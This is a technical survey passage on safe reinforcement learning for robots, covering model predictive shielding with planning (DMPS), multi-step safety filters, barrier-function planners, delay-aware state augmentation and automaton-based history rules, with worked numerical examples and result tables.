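Planning can also help while the backup policy still works. Suppose a pallet blocks the warehouse robot's path, but there is room to drive around it. The task policy proposes driving straight on, and an ordinary model predictive shield rejects this and brakes. The same thing happens at the next step, and the robot ends up stopped in front of the pallet, safe but unable to deliver anything.

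Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the shield's check but plan the replacement action. When the shield rejects a proposal, their method, DMPS, looks for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\ \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}\,r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^{n}\,Q(s_n,a_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_0,\dots,s_n\in R .$$

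$R$ is the set of states that are recoverable under the backup policy, and the model predicts each state from the one before. The sum is the reward during the plan. $Q$ is the task policy's learned estimate of the reward that follows, which lets the planner account for what lies beyond its horizon. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent can pass an obstacle on either side, and both routes look equally good within the horizon. Further along the right route is a puddle that would reduce the reward. The planner goes left because $Q$ is higher at the end of that plan.

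For example, suppose each step gives a reward of $-1$, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each plan is five steps long. If the learned value is 10 at the end of the left route and 6 at the end of the right one, the left plan scores about 4.6 and the right plan about 0.8.

The constraint keeps the backup policy available throughout, so the robot can abandon its plan after any step and still brake in time. The safety proof for ordinary shielding therefore still applies. Like ordinary shielding, the method needs an exact deterministic model, a backup policy and, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* points out, a representation of the safe states.

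The same constraint prevents DMPS from planning most recoveries that the backup policy cannot perform. If the backup policy only brakes, the car 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s starts outside $R$, so no plan satisfies the formula. The published search algorithm checks only the states after the start, so it could still find a recovery if one action brought the car back into $R$, but it would miss any recovery that takes two actions.

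### Searching a tree of actions

Trying every sequence would take too long. With ten candidate actions per step, there are already 100,000 sequences of five steps. DMPS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising sequences:

1. Sample ten random actions from the current state. Keep those that lead to states in $R$, and give each one its learned value $Q$ as a first estimate. If none is left, report failure.
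2. Follow a path through the tree, preferring actions with a high estimate or few earlier visits.
3. At the end of the path, sample ten more actions and again keep only those that lead to states in $R$.
4. Update the estimates along the path, using the rewards collected on it and the learned value at its end.
5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the path with the highest estimates.

The agent executes only the first action of that path. If the search fails, it executes the backup policy's action instead.

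Random sampling is most likely to fail when few of the robot's possible actions lead to a state in $R$. If only 5% do, ten samples miss all of them about 60% of the time. The backup action always leads to a state in $R$, so adding it to the samples would give the search at least one action to start from.

The search explored about 1,000 states and took 0.4 seconds per planned step on average. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised, single-threaded Python code and expect that a faster language and several processor cores would cut the time considerably. They also found that the amount of searching needed to reach ten states at a given depth grew roughly exponentially with depth, for depths from 2 to 9.

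### Training with the planner

Each rejection adds two records to the training data. One pairs the proposed action with a large penalty and no next state. The other contains the action the agent executed, with its real reward and outcome. The task policy therefore learns that its proposal was bad and also gets an example of a better action. DMPS can use the second record because it builds on TD3, which can learn from actions another policy chose.

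Ordinary shielding gives the task policy poorer examples because its replacement actions only stop the robot. In many of the experiments, shielding intervened more often as training went on. The task policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so obstacles repeatedly blocked it.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues define recovery regret to measure how much reward the replacement actions lose:

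$$RR=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[I(s)\,\big(V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,a_{\text{rec}}(s))\big)\Big].$$

$I(s)$ is 1 where the shield takes over and 0 elsewhere. $V^{*}(s)$ is the most reward any policy could earn from $s$, and $Q^{*}$ is the reward for taking the replacement action once and acting optimally afterwards. The average is over the states the agent visits, with later states counting for less. If the best possible reward from a state is 10, and braking once reduces it to 9.6, the loss there is 0.4. A robot that keeps braking in front of the pallet incurs a loss at every step. Dividing the regret by $1-\gamma$ gives the total discounted reward lost to replacement actions.

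For a single state, the paper proves that the loss is at most

$$2B\gamma^{n}+\epsilon_m .$$

$B$ is the largest error of the learned value among the states that the agent can reach in $n$ steps. The error counts twice because the learned value may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. It is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ because the learned value enters only after $n$ steps. The other term, $\epsilon_m$, is the gap between the planner's score for the plan the search finds and its score for the highest-scoring plan. This gap goes to zero as the search samples more actions.

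The main text therefore gives a regret of order $\gamma^n$ for an unlimited search. This holds if rewards are bounded, the learned value is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. For robots that can move arbitrarily far away, the appendix gives a regret of order $n\gamma^n$. A longer plan can take such a robot further from where it started, and the error in the learned value may grow with that distance.

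Neither version explains why a short plan should work. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\gamma^5$ is 0.95, so five steps of planning lower the first bound by only 5% compared with no planning. Halving it would take 69 steps. The second bound falls by about 0.1% over the first five steps. The quality of the learned value, which improves with training, probably matters much more in practice.

The proof also assumes that the planner may choose the best sequence of actions, but the backup policy can rule that sequence out. The robot crossing an aisle ahead of a forklift, for example, could not stop safely halfway. If its backup policy is to stop on the spot, DMPS excludes the crossing, and the resulting loss remains however long the planning horizon is.

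### Results on 13 tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS with a horizon of five steps on 13 simulated tasks, using five random seeds. By the end of training, neither DMPS nor ordinary shielding had to intervene in the five static tasks, such as driving around a fixed obstacle. DMPS earned clearly more reward than ordinary shielding on two of these tasks and slightly less on one.

The other eight combine four tasks with two kinds of robot. In one task, obstacles circle on the way to the goal. In the other three, one or two round walls surround the goal, each with a rotating opening. The hardest version has thicker walls, which leave less time to get through. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps.

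| Robot and task | Interventions per episode, ordinary shield | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Return, ordinary shield | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Any direction, one wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Any direction, two walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Any direction, two thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two wheels, moving obstacles | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
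| Two wheels, one wall | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two wheels, two walls | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two wheels, two thick walls | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

DMPS averages 21.3 interventions per episode and ordinary shielding averages 90.4, which agrees with the 76% reduction the paper reports. The paper's text also gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, but these do not match its table.

The number of interventions fell most with two thick walls and the robot that can accelerate in any direction. Ordinary shielding pushed this robot back whenever it tried to pass the first opening, and even late in training most runs never got through. With DMPS, the robot passed the openings early on, but at first the learned value was too poor to guide it reliably to the centre. In one early run, the robot retreated from the second wall and stayed stuck for a while before it got through.

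For the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, DMPS still intervened 105 times per episode, so the robot did not learn to avoid triggering the shield even with planning. DMPS's advantage in return was also smaller than the variation between runs.

### One step against several

The most direct comparison of horizons uses the task with two thick walls and the robot that accelerates in any direction. Banerjee and colleagues trained this robot with horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps. With a horizon of 1, it earned much less reward and triggered the shield much more often than with a horizon of 5. With a horizon of 9, it reached good performance sooner than with 5 but ended at the same level.

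All three versions used the same kind of safety check and a learned value to estimate rewards beyond the end of the plan. If that value were exact, planning one step would be enough, just as a one-step check is enough with an exact safety critic. During training, the value is far from exact. A longer plan replaces part of the estimate with simulated rewards, and in this task it can also cover most of a passage through an opening. The extra steps matter less as the learned value improves, which would explain why planning 5 and 9 steps gave similar results by the end.

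This result comes from a single environment that is difficult for a planner that looks only one step ahead, but a second experiment in a much simpler setting supports the same conclusion. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles across its route. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" left the agent standing in front of the obstacles. Their own shield simulates how it would correct the agent's next moves and uses the results to update the agent's values for nearby cells.

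When the shield used a one-move lookahead, the agent looped and had not reached the goal after 30 steps. With a two-move lookahead, it found the new shortest route. Over several starting positions, its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest ones, partly because the agent sometimes makes a random safe move to escape loops. A three-move lookahead reduced this to 5% but raised the computing time per move from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

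The shields kept the agent safe at every horizon, so both experiments measure progress rather than safety. They show that an agent that looks only one step ahead when choosing among safe actions can get stuck, and that planning a few more steps ahead can free it. They do not test whether a longer plan can rescue an agent that has already left the states its shield can protect.

### Spreading a correction over several steps

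Standard model predictive safety filters plan many steps ahead, but their objective depends only on the next action. At each step, the filter considers sequences of $H$ actions that satisfy every constraint and end in an invariant set, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the task policy's proposal.

The remaining actions only have to be safe, so the filter may let a drone fly almost up to a boundary and then correct it sharply. Once the drone has moved away, the task policy steers it back and the filter intervenes again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduce this chatter by adding the next few corrections to the objective:

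$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\big\|\pi(x_j)-u_j\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the action that the task policy would propose $j$ steps from now, and $u_j$ is the planned action. With $M=1$ this is the standard filter. The filter gets the future proposals by running the task policy in the model, which is impossible if a human operator is steering. In the experiments, the weights $w_j$ fell by 15% per step, so nearer corrections counted more.

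$M$ affects how smoothly the filter acts but not its safety guarantee. As with shielding, the rest of a valid plan stays valid after its first action, and the invariant set's controller can add one more action at the end. So if a valid plan exists at the first step and the model's errors stay within a known bound, a valid plan exists at every later step.

In simulation, a cart had to follow a moving target without letting its pole tilt more than 9.2 degrees. Compared with the standard filter, the multi-step version reduced the largest correction by up to 52% and the overall size of the corrections by up to 25% (medians). Solving the problem took about 7%, 22% and 60% longer for $M$ = 2, 5 and 10, respectively.

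On a small real drone, setting $M=10$ reduced the swings near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. This filter changed the drone's commands on 194 of 497 steps, compared with 76 for the standard filter, because it started earlier and corrected more gently. Comparing the filters only by the number of overridden steps would therefore wrongly favor the standard one.

### Planning when no safe plan exists

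DMPS and the multi-step filter both rely on a safe way out of the current state. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) gives its planner a separate recovery mode for when it finds none.

Their agent, called PECTS, has no task policy and plans every action. It learns the dynamics with a group of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and how uncertain it is. It also learns a barrier function $h$, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, from a sensor that labels nearby states. For each planned step it computes

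$$\Gamma(s,a)=h(\mu)-\kappa\,h(s)-L\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\Sigma$ describes the random spread around it, and $L$ limits how fast $h$ can change. With $\kappa=0.95$, a plan is acceptable if $h$ never falls by more than 5% in a step, after subtracting an allowance for randomness. Among acceptable plans, the agent looks for the one with the most reward.

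If every candidate plan fails the test at some step, the planner starts again from a neutral guess. After five failed attempts, it drops both the reward and the constraint and solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\frac{\Gamma(s_\tau,a_\tau)}{\tau+1}\Big].$$

The division by $\tau+1$ gives early improvements more weight. Later ones still count, so the planner can accept a step that lowers $h$ if it leads to safety. Suppose $h$ is −0.2 and randomness is negligible. A plan that takes $h$ to −0.3 and then to 0.3 scores about 0.18, while one that takes it to −0.1 and keeps it there scores about 0.09. The planner chooses the first plan, but a one-step version would choose the second and might never reach safety.

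However, the value −0.3 partway through the plan may mean a collision. The formula penalizes a plan for passing through an obstacle but does not forbid it, so a good enough position on the far side could outweigh the crash. A designer can avoid this by keeping failures as a hard constraint and relaxing only the margin around them, at least when the locations of the failures are known.

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on two tasks with three simulated robots. They trained five agents for each combination and evaluated each agent on 200 episodes. PECTS had no violations in any of the six settings, while every other method had some in at least one. The closest method was another planner, which used a large penalty for unsafe states instead of the barrier condition. It had no violations in five settings but violated the constraints in about 10% of episodes in the sixth.

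These results don't measure the recovery mode. The agent entered it early in training, less and less often later, and never in the final evaluation. The paper includes no test with the recovery mode switched off, and none that starts the robot in a state where the ordinary search fails.

### Executing one action or the whole plan

All these planners execute one action and then plan again. They use the planned sequence mainly to judge its first action, and the agent may never carry out the rest. With DMPS, the task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check, so the agent can abandon a planned route around a pallet after a single step.

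Replanning keeps prediction errors from piling up. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most $\lambda$ per step. After $n$ steps the error can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^{n}-1}{\lambda-1}\qquad(\lambda\neq 1).$$

With $\varepsilon$ of 1 cm and $\lambda$ of 1.2, this is about 7 cm after 5 steps, 26 cm after 10 and 4.7 m after 25. An agent that commits to the whole plan is exposed to all of this error, whereas one that replans measures its real state after every step and starts the next prediction from there.

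A new measurement doesn't correct the model, though. Suppose the planner assumes the car can brake at its usual 2 m/s², but the loaded car can manage only 1.5 m/s². At 4 m/s and 4.5 m from the wall, the planner predicts that the car will stop within 4 m, but it needs 5.3 m. Even if the planner detects the error after one step, it is too late to stop before the wall. Replanning helps with pushes and small errors, but a model that overestimates the brakes must be made more cautious or given a larger margin. For PECTS, Kaypak and colleagues prove that the real system satisfies the barrier condition if $\Gamma$ exceeds $L$ times the combined error in the predicted mean and spread.

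Replanning from scratch can also make the agent alternate between two equally good routes, as happened with the stored recoveries that steered left and right of a pillar. PECTS starts each search from its previous plan, shifted by one step, so the agent is less likely to change route suddenly. The published DMPS search starts from an empty tree each time.

Finally, the agent needs the new plan before its next action is due. A simulator can be paused for the 0.4 seconds DMPS takes to plan, but a car at 4 m/s travels 1.6 m in that time. A real robot that acts ten times a second would have to execute about four actions from an older plan, or from the backup policy, while the planner runs. The planner should start from the state predicted for the end of that delay.

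### Choosing the horizon

How long a plan has to be depends on what keeps the agent safe after it ends.

| Planner | What it maximises | What protects the agent after the plan | Steps in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPS | reward and learned value | the backup policy, which works from every planned state | 5 |
| Multi-step filter | closeness to the task policy | an invariant set at the end | 10 or 20, with up to 10 in the objective |
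| PECTS, normal mode | reward | the learned barrier function | 25 or 40 |
| PECTS, recovery mode | improvement in the barrier function | nothing | 25 or 40 |

With DMPS, a short horizon reduces reward but not safety, so a designer can start with a few steps and add more only if the agent gets stuck. A filter whose plan must end in an invariant set needs enough steps to reach that set. The car, for example, needs four steps to brake from 4 m/s.

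Without a backup policy or an invariant set, the plan should cover the recovery at least until the robot's situation starts to improve. Suppose a robot in a dead end has to move closer to one shelf before it can turn around. If the planner's horizon ends before the benefit of turning appears, it will leave the robot where it is. One of the PECTS robots has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it can stop within half a second, which is exactly the length of its horizon (25 steps of 0.02 seconds).

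Beyond this point, longer plans become less reliable as well as slower. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that can move one cell per step. By the third step it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid, and a planner that must avoid all of them has little room left. The theoretical bounds in PECTS also become less useful over longer horizons. In one test drive, the best bound on the probability of leaving the safe set stayed near zero over 25 steps, but over 40 and 50 steps it rose when the robot was close to the walls. The robot had no violations in the evaluation, so the longer bounds were probably too pessimistic. Learned critics also predict distant events less reliably. Ju and colleagues gave failures far in the future less weight in training because those labels are less certain.

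A designer can use recorded runs to find how far ahead the model's predictions are useful. The model predicts each run 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead from many starting points, and the designer compares the predictions with what happened. Once the typical error exceeds the robot's margin from obstacles, further steps add little. Within that range, the shortest horizon that performs as well as one twice as long is usually the best choice. Recording the chosen horizon in seconds as well as steps is useful, because five steps last 2.5 seconds for the car in these examples but a tenth of a second for the PECTS robots.

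## Giving the policy its recent actions as input

The planners and shields in the earlier sections assume that the agent's current state contains everything that affects what happens next. Sensor readings often leave some of this out. For example, a command may still be on its way to the motors, the brakes may be worn, or a safety rule may depend on an earlier action. A record of recent actions can supply the missing information.

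### One reading, two outcomes

Suppose the car is 5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, but every command now takes effect one step (half a second) late. The car is about to carry out the command the agent sent one step ago, which the agent can no longer change. The table shows where each pending command would leave the car.

| Pending command | Half a second later | Distance needed to stop | Can the car still stop? |
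|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.75 m, 5 m/s | 6.25 m | no |
| Coast | 3.00 m, 4 m/s | 4.00 m | no |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 3.25 m, 3 m/s | 2.25 m | yes |

The distance and speed readings are the same in all three cases. A stopping-margin check that uses only these readings calculates a one-metre margin each time, so it passes two cases in which the car is certain to crash.

At 5 m, full braking is the best choice whatever command is pending. At 6.5 m and the same speed, the agent can safely coast on the next step if the pending command is to brake, but it has to brake if the pending command is to coast. A safe check that ignored the pending command would have to brake in both cases, sometimes slowing the car unnecessarily.

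### Adding the pending commands to the state

If commands take effect $d$ steps late, the agent can use the augmented state

$$x_t=(s_t,\ a_{t-d},\ a_{t-d+1},\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The first action in the list takes effect now and drops out at the next step, when the agent's new action is added to the end. The next augmented state therefore depends only on the current one and the new action, which restores the Markov property. Ordinary learning algorithms then work without changes. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that the reformulation preserves the best achievable performance.

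The same construction works when sensor readings arrive late, if the last state received, $s_{t-d}$, replaces $s_t$. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that states and actions from before $s_{t-d}$ would add nothing, because $s_{t-d}$ already contains their effects.

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With three possible commands, a delay of one step triples the number of states, and a delay of four steps multiplies it by 81. A neural network's input grows only in proportion to the delay, but the network still has more situations to learn.

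If the dynamics are known and not random, the agent can replace the list with a prediction. It simulates the pending commands and chooses its action for the state they lead to, such as 3 m and 4 m/s in the coasting case. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) shows that a control barrier function keeps its guarantee if the filter applies its usual rule to the predicted state. The guarantee also requires that the commands already pending when the filter starts don't cause a failure, since the filter can't change them. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) extends the approach to systems that also have input limits.

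Model predictive shielding needs a similar change. The shield must simulate the pending commands first, then the proposed action, then the backup policy. A stationary car near the wall is in the invariant set only if no acceleration command is pending.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) recommends combining a delay-aware state with a safety filter, and describes one-step correction layers as a last resort against violations caused by delay. Such a layer also needs the predicted state. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025), a study of flexible aircraft wings, assumes that a command has its main effect two steps later, and so certifies safety two steps ahead. Lu and colleagues' counterexample to one-step checks has the same structure.

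### Safety experiments with delays

Even a short delay can stop an agent from learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), a one-step delay reduced soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, to nearly random performance on the simplest task. SAC did learn when it was given the augmented state as input.

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for a car with the same half-second steps and acceleration limits as the one in these examples. In a driving simulator, the car approached a crossing at the same time as another car or a pedestrian, and the shield received information up to three steps late. The shield stores the actions the car has taken since the last reading and uses them to determine where the car is now. It has no such record for the pedestrian, so it allows an action only if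 it is safe for every move the pedestrian could have made.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute these shields by first solving the problem without a delay and discarding every state from which failure is unavoidable. They then solve it for a delay of one step, discard more states, and repeat this for longer delays. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the delay. The table gives the computing time for the pedestrian shield and results from a separate grid world, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The grid results are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

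| Delay | Time to compute the pedestrian shield | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The driving tests had no safety violations, although rounding in the model occasionally left the pedestrian shield with no approved action. In the grid, the robot collected more than a third fewer treasures with a three-step delay, because the shield had to keep it further from the child's last known position.

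When delays vary, the agent also needs the age of its latest reading, and its list of actions must cover the longest possible delay. Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency*, trained a simulated car to join a highway using roadside sensors whose readings arrived up to two seconds late. The policy receives the late reading, its age and the car's actions since that reading was taken. A mask hides older actions, and a separate stopping-distance rule can override the policy. With a recurrent network processing these inputs, the whole system, including the override, merged successfully in over 99% of attempts in dense traffic.

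A delay can increase safety violations much more in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested the robot model $\pi0.5$ on simulated tabletop tasks without compensating for delay. They counted a violation when the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm or pressed on something other than its target with more than 150 newtons. With the camera in its usual position, a 400-millisecond delay raised the share of episodes with a violation from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%.

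The delay therefore added 3.5 percentage points in one case and 37 in the other. Liu and Thapa Magar suggest that each problem uses up part of the safety margin and that harm occurs only when none is left. Delays of this size are realistic, since the model took 221 milliseconds to compute one chunk of actions on a consumer graphics card.

### Hidden speed and worn brakes

If a car's only sensor measures the distance to the wall, the agent can't tell from a single reading whether the car can stop. With two readings half a second apart, it can calculate the car's average speed over that time, and then use the last action to work out the current speed. A short window of readings and actions is enough here because the missing information is recent.

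Worn brakes are harder to detect. Suppose the car is again 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, this time with no delay. Good brakes stop it in 4 m, but worn brakes that decelerate it at only 1.5 m/s² need 5.3 m. If the car braked fully during the previous step, its speed fell by 1 m/s with good brakes and by 0.75 m/s with worn ones, so the policy can detect the wear from the command together with the two speeds.

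If the car has only coasted, even a long history in the policy's input contains no evidence about the brakes. The agent then has to assume the weakest plausible brakes or test them early, while there is still room to stop.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some safety rules concern the order or timing of events. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine to rescue divers, a rule could require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. From the same position, the submarine may have enough time to surface one step after the pickup but not 29 steps after it.

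*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. For the Seaquest rule, the automaton is essentially a counter with just over 30 states. It starts when the submarine picks up a diver, resets when the submarine surfaces, and enters a violation state if the deadline passes.

Let $q_t$ be the automaton's state and $L(s)$ the relevant events in state $s$, such as "at the surface". The automaton's rule $\Delta$ then gives

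$$q_{t+1}=\Delta\big(q_t,\ L(s_{t+1})\big).$$

If the environment is Markov, the pair $(s_t,q_t)$ is too, because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The agent breaks the rule when it reaches a pair whose automaton state is the violation state. This turns a rule about history into a rule about states the agent must never reach, which is how the earlier sections define failure. It also enlarges the state space, since a grid with 225 cells and an automaton with 22 states give 4,950 pairs.

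### RECREG's backup policy and risk budget

RECREG trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Discounting begins only after a violation, so a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one. This matters for deadlines because an ordinary critic with $\gamma=0.85$ would give a certain violation 30 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

For each action the task policy proposes, the method estimates $p(s_t,q_t,a)$, the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. Recovery RL's critic instead assumes that the combined policy continues, which Goodall and Belardinelli argue leads to unnecessary overrides. The agent executes the proposal only if

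$$p(s_t,q_t,a)<\varepsilon_t,\qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_t \varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the total risk the designer accepts for an episode. If 5% is spread evenly over 400 steps, each step's share is 0.0125%. For a task with no end, the shares $\varepsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$ add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. Equal shares are usually too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget that deducts only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

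The paper's first theorem states that the whole episode then has a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk from the start is below $\varepsilon$. The proof has a gap because it bounds the risk of every earlier step by $\varepsilon_t$, and this bound need not hold when the backup policy is acting.

Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable 4% risk, and a risk budget of 5% is spread evenly over 100 steps. The shield overrides the first action, but the risk remains. If the agent survives, the task policy can still take a risk of almost 0.05% on each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total risk to about 8.6%. A correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$, which can approach $2\varepsilon$. A designer can get the intended guarantee by subtracting the initial risk from the budget before dividing it among the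 steps.

### The safety-aware update

RECREG also changes what the task policy learns from a rejected proposal. Its learning target is

$$Q(s,q,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',q',a')\big] & \text{if } p(s,q,a)<\varepsilon_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rejected action gets a value of zero, whatever happens after the override. The executed backup action gets an ordinary update with its real outcome. Recovery RL's relabelling would instead credit the rejected action with any reward that followed the override.

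Using zero as the value of rejected actions works only if rewards are never negative, which the proof assumes. One of the paper's tests, media streaming, has rewards of 0 or −1 per step. Zero would then be the highest possible value, so the update would favour rejected actions. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this problem in episodes of fixed length.

The guarantee also depends on how the agent obtains $p$. RECREG has an exact mode, which uses known transition probabilities, a model-based mode, which estimates them by counting, and a model-free mode, which learns $p$ directly. The main assumptions are these:

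- The automaton expresses the rule correctly and receives the right events.
- A finite horizon is long enough to reveal any action whose risk exceeds the limit. For the Seaquest deadline, Goodall and Belardinelli look 50 steps ahead.
- In the learned modes, the estimates have become accurate. For convergence, the agent must try every action in every state again and again.

The last assumption conflicts with the purpose of the shield, which is to stop the agent from trying rejected actions. If the shield rejects a harmless action, the agent may never collect the data needed to correct that mistake. The model-based bound also requires an unrealistic amount of data. For a grid with 400 states, a horizon of 4 and an error of 0.0005, its leading term is about 26 billion visits to each state-action pair.

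### Results in small worlds and in Seaquest

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in small simulated worlds, using ten random seeds per method. The table gives the probability of completing an episode without a violation, with the average return in brackets.

| Task | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 95.1% (−21.4) | 98.5% (−22.9) | 96.1% (−21.7) | 95.7% (−23.2) |
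| Bridge crossing | 100% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 98.2% (0.00) |
| Coloured grid with a deadline | 99.7% (26.3) | 99.6% (23.2) | 97.9% (26.5) | 97.4% (11.3) |
| Small Pacman | 99.7% (1.00) | 98.4% (0.06) | 89.4% (0.91) | 97.3% (0.49) |

Only the coloured grid has a rule that depends on history. An agent that enters a certain kind of cell must reach another kind within ten steps and stay there for two, so the rule in effect requires recovery within a time limit. Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores safety, earned a reward of 32.7 on this grid and broke the rule in every episode. All three RECREG modes kept most of that reward with few violations. The paper gives the grid's safety target as 99% in one place and 97.5% in another, and the model-free version meets only the lower target.

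In Pacman, which has 8,124 states, neither learned version reached the 99% target, and the model-based one earned almost no reward. Exact knowledge of the dynamics made a large difference. The results tables do not include Recovery RL, which Goodall and Belardinelli name as the closest competing method.

For Seaquest they combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a recurrent model of its environment. Before each action, the agent simulates 512 possible futures in this model. These are the results for the 30-step rule, over five seeds:

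| Method | Return | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a safety mechanism | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 580 | 1.9 |
| An earlier shield by the same authors | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| CPO | 342 | 22.0 |

RECREG reduced violations by a factor of seven without losing reward. Its differences from the earlier shield are within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show that RECREG's changes helped here. The guarantee also doesn't apply, because the agent could take a 1% risk at every step, and over an episode of 27,000 steps those allowances add up to 270, far more than any meaningful budget.

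### Learning the rule from labelled examples

A designer may recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to write the rule down. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent network on recorded stretches of behaviour, each labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". The network keeps a summary $h_t$ of the history and gives each step a probability $p_t$ of being safe. The probability for the whole stretch is their product:

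$$P(\text{safe})=\prod_{t=0}^{T}p_t(s_t,h_t,a_t).$$

One very unsafe step is enough to make the product small, so the network can learn which steps were responsible even though the labels do not mark individual steps. But small errors also multiply, so the network may rate a long harmless stretch as probably unsafe.

The logarithm of the product is a sum over steps, which standard reinforcement learning can handle like a reward. Low and Kumar add this sum to SAC's objective and adjust its weight automatically until enough episodes are safe. Their policy takes both the current state and $h_t$ as input. A version without $h_t$ could not fully satisfy the constraint, so including history in the training signal was not enough.

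The method requires unsafe examples before safe training can start. Low and Kumar collected these examples by training an agent without constraints, which would be risky on a real machine. They also labelled them using a fixed criterion hidden from the learner, so they did not test how well the method works with inconsistent human judgements.

### What each kind of memory can forget

The methods in this section carry history in three ways, and each can lose different information.

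| Memory | What it keeps | What it can forget | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | the last $k$ actions and readings | anything older than $k$ steps | the length $k$ |
| Automaton | progress through a written rule, for any length of time | anything the rule does not mention | the rule and reliable event detection |
| Recurrent network | whatever training made useful | potentially anything, without warning | training data that includes the relevant events |

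When the delay is known and constant, a window of pending commands contains all the history that matters. A fixed window fails when a rule has no time limit. Suppose a warehouse robot that has touched a leaking container must stay out of the food aisle until someone cleans the robot. The record of that contact eventually drops out of any fixed window. An automaton needs only three states to track this rule (clean, contaminated and violation), but it will be in the wrong state if a sensor misses the leak. The automaton also can't represent worn brakes unless the designer adds an event for them.

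A recurrent network can handle changing delays and gradual wear without an explicit rule. Alves Neto considers such networks easier to scale than windows but harder to train, especially when an action's consequences appear much later. Goodall and Belardinelli's Seaquest agent relies on recurrent memory. The automaton only labels violations in the training data, so the recurrent model must learn to track the deadline. It trains on 64-step sequences, which cover a 30-step deadline but would provide little training signal for remembering a pickup 200 steps earlier.

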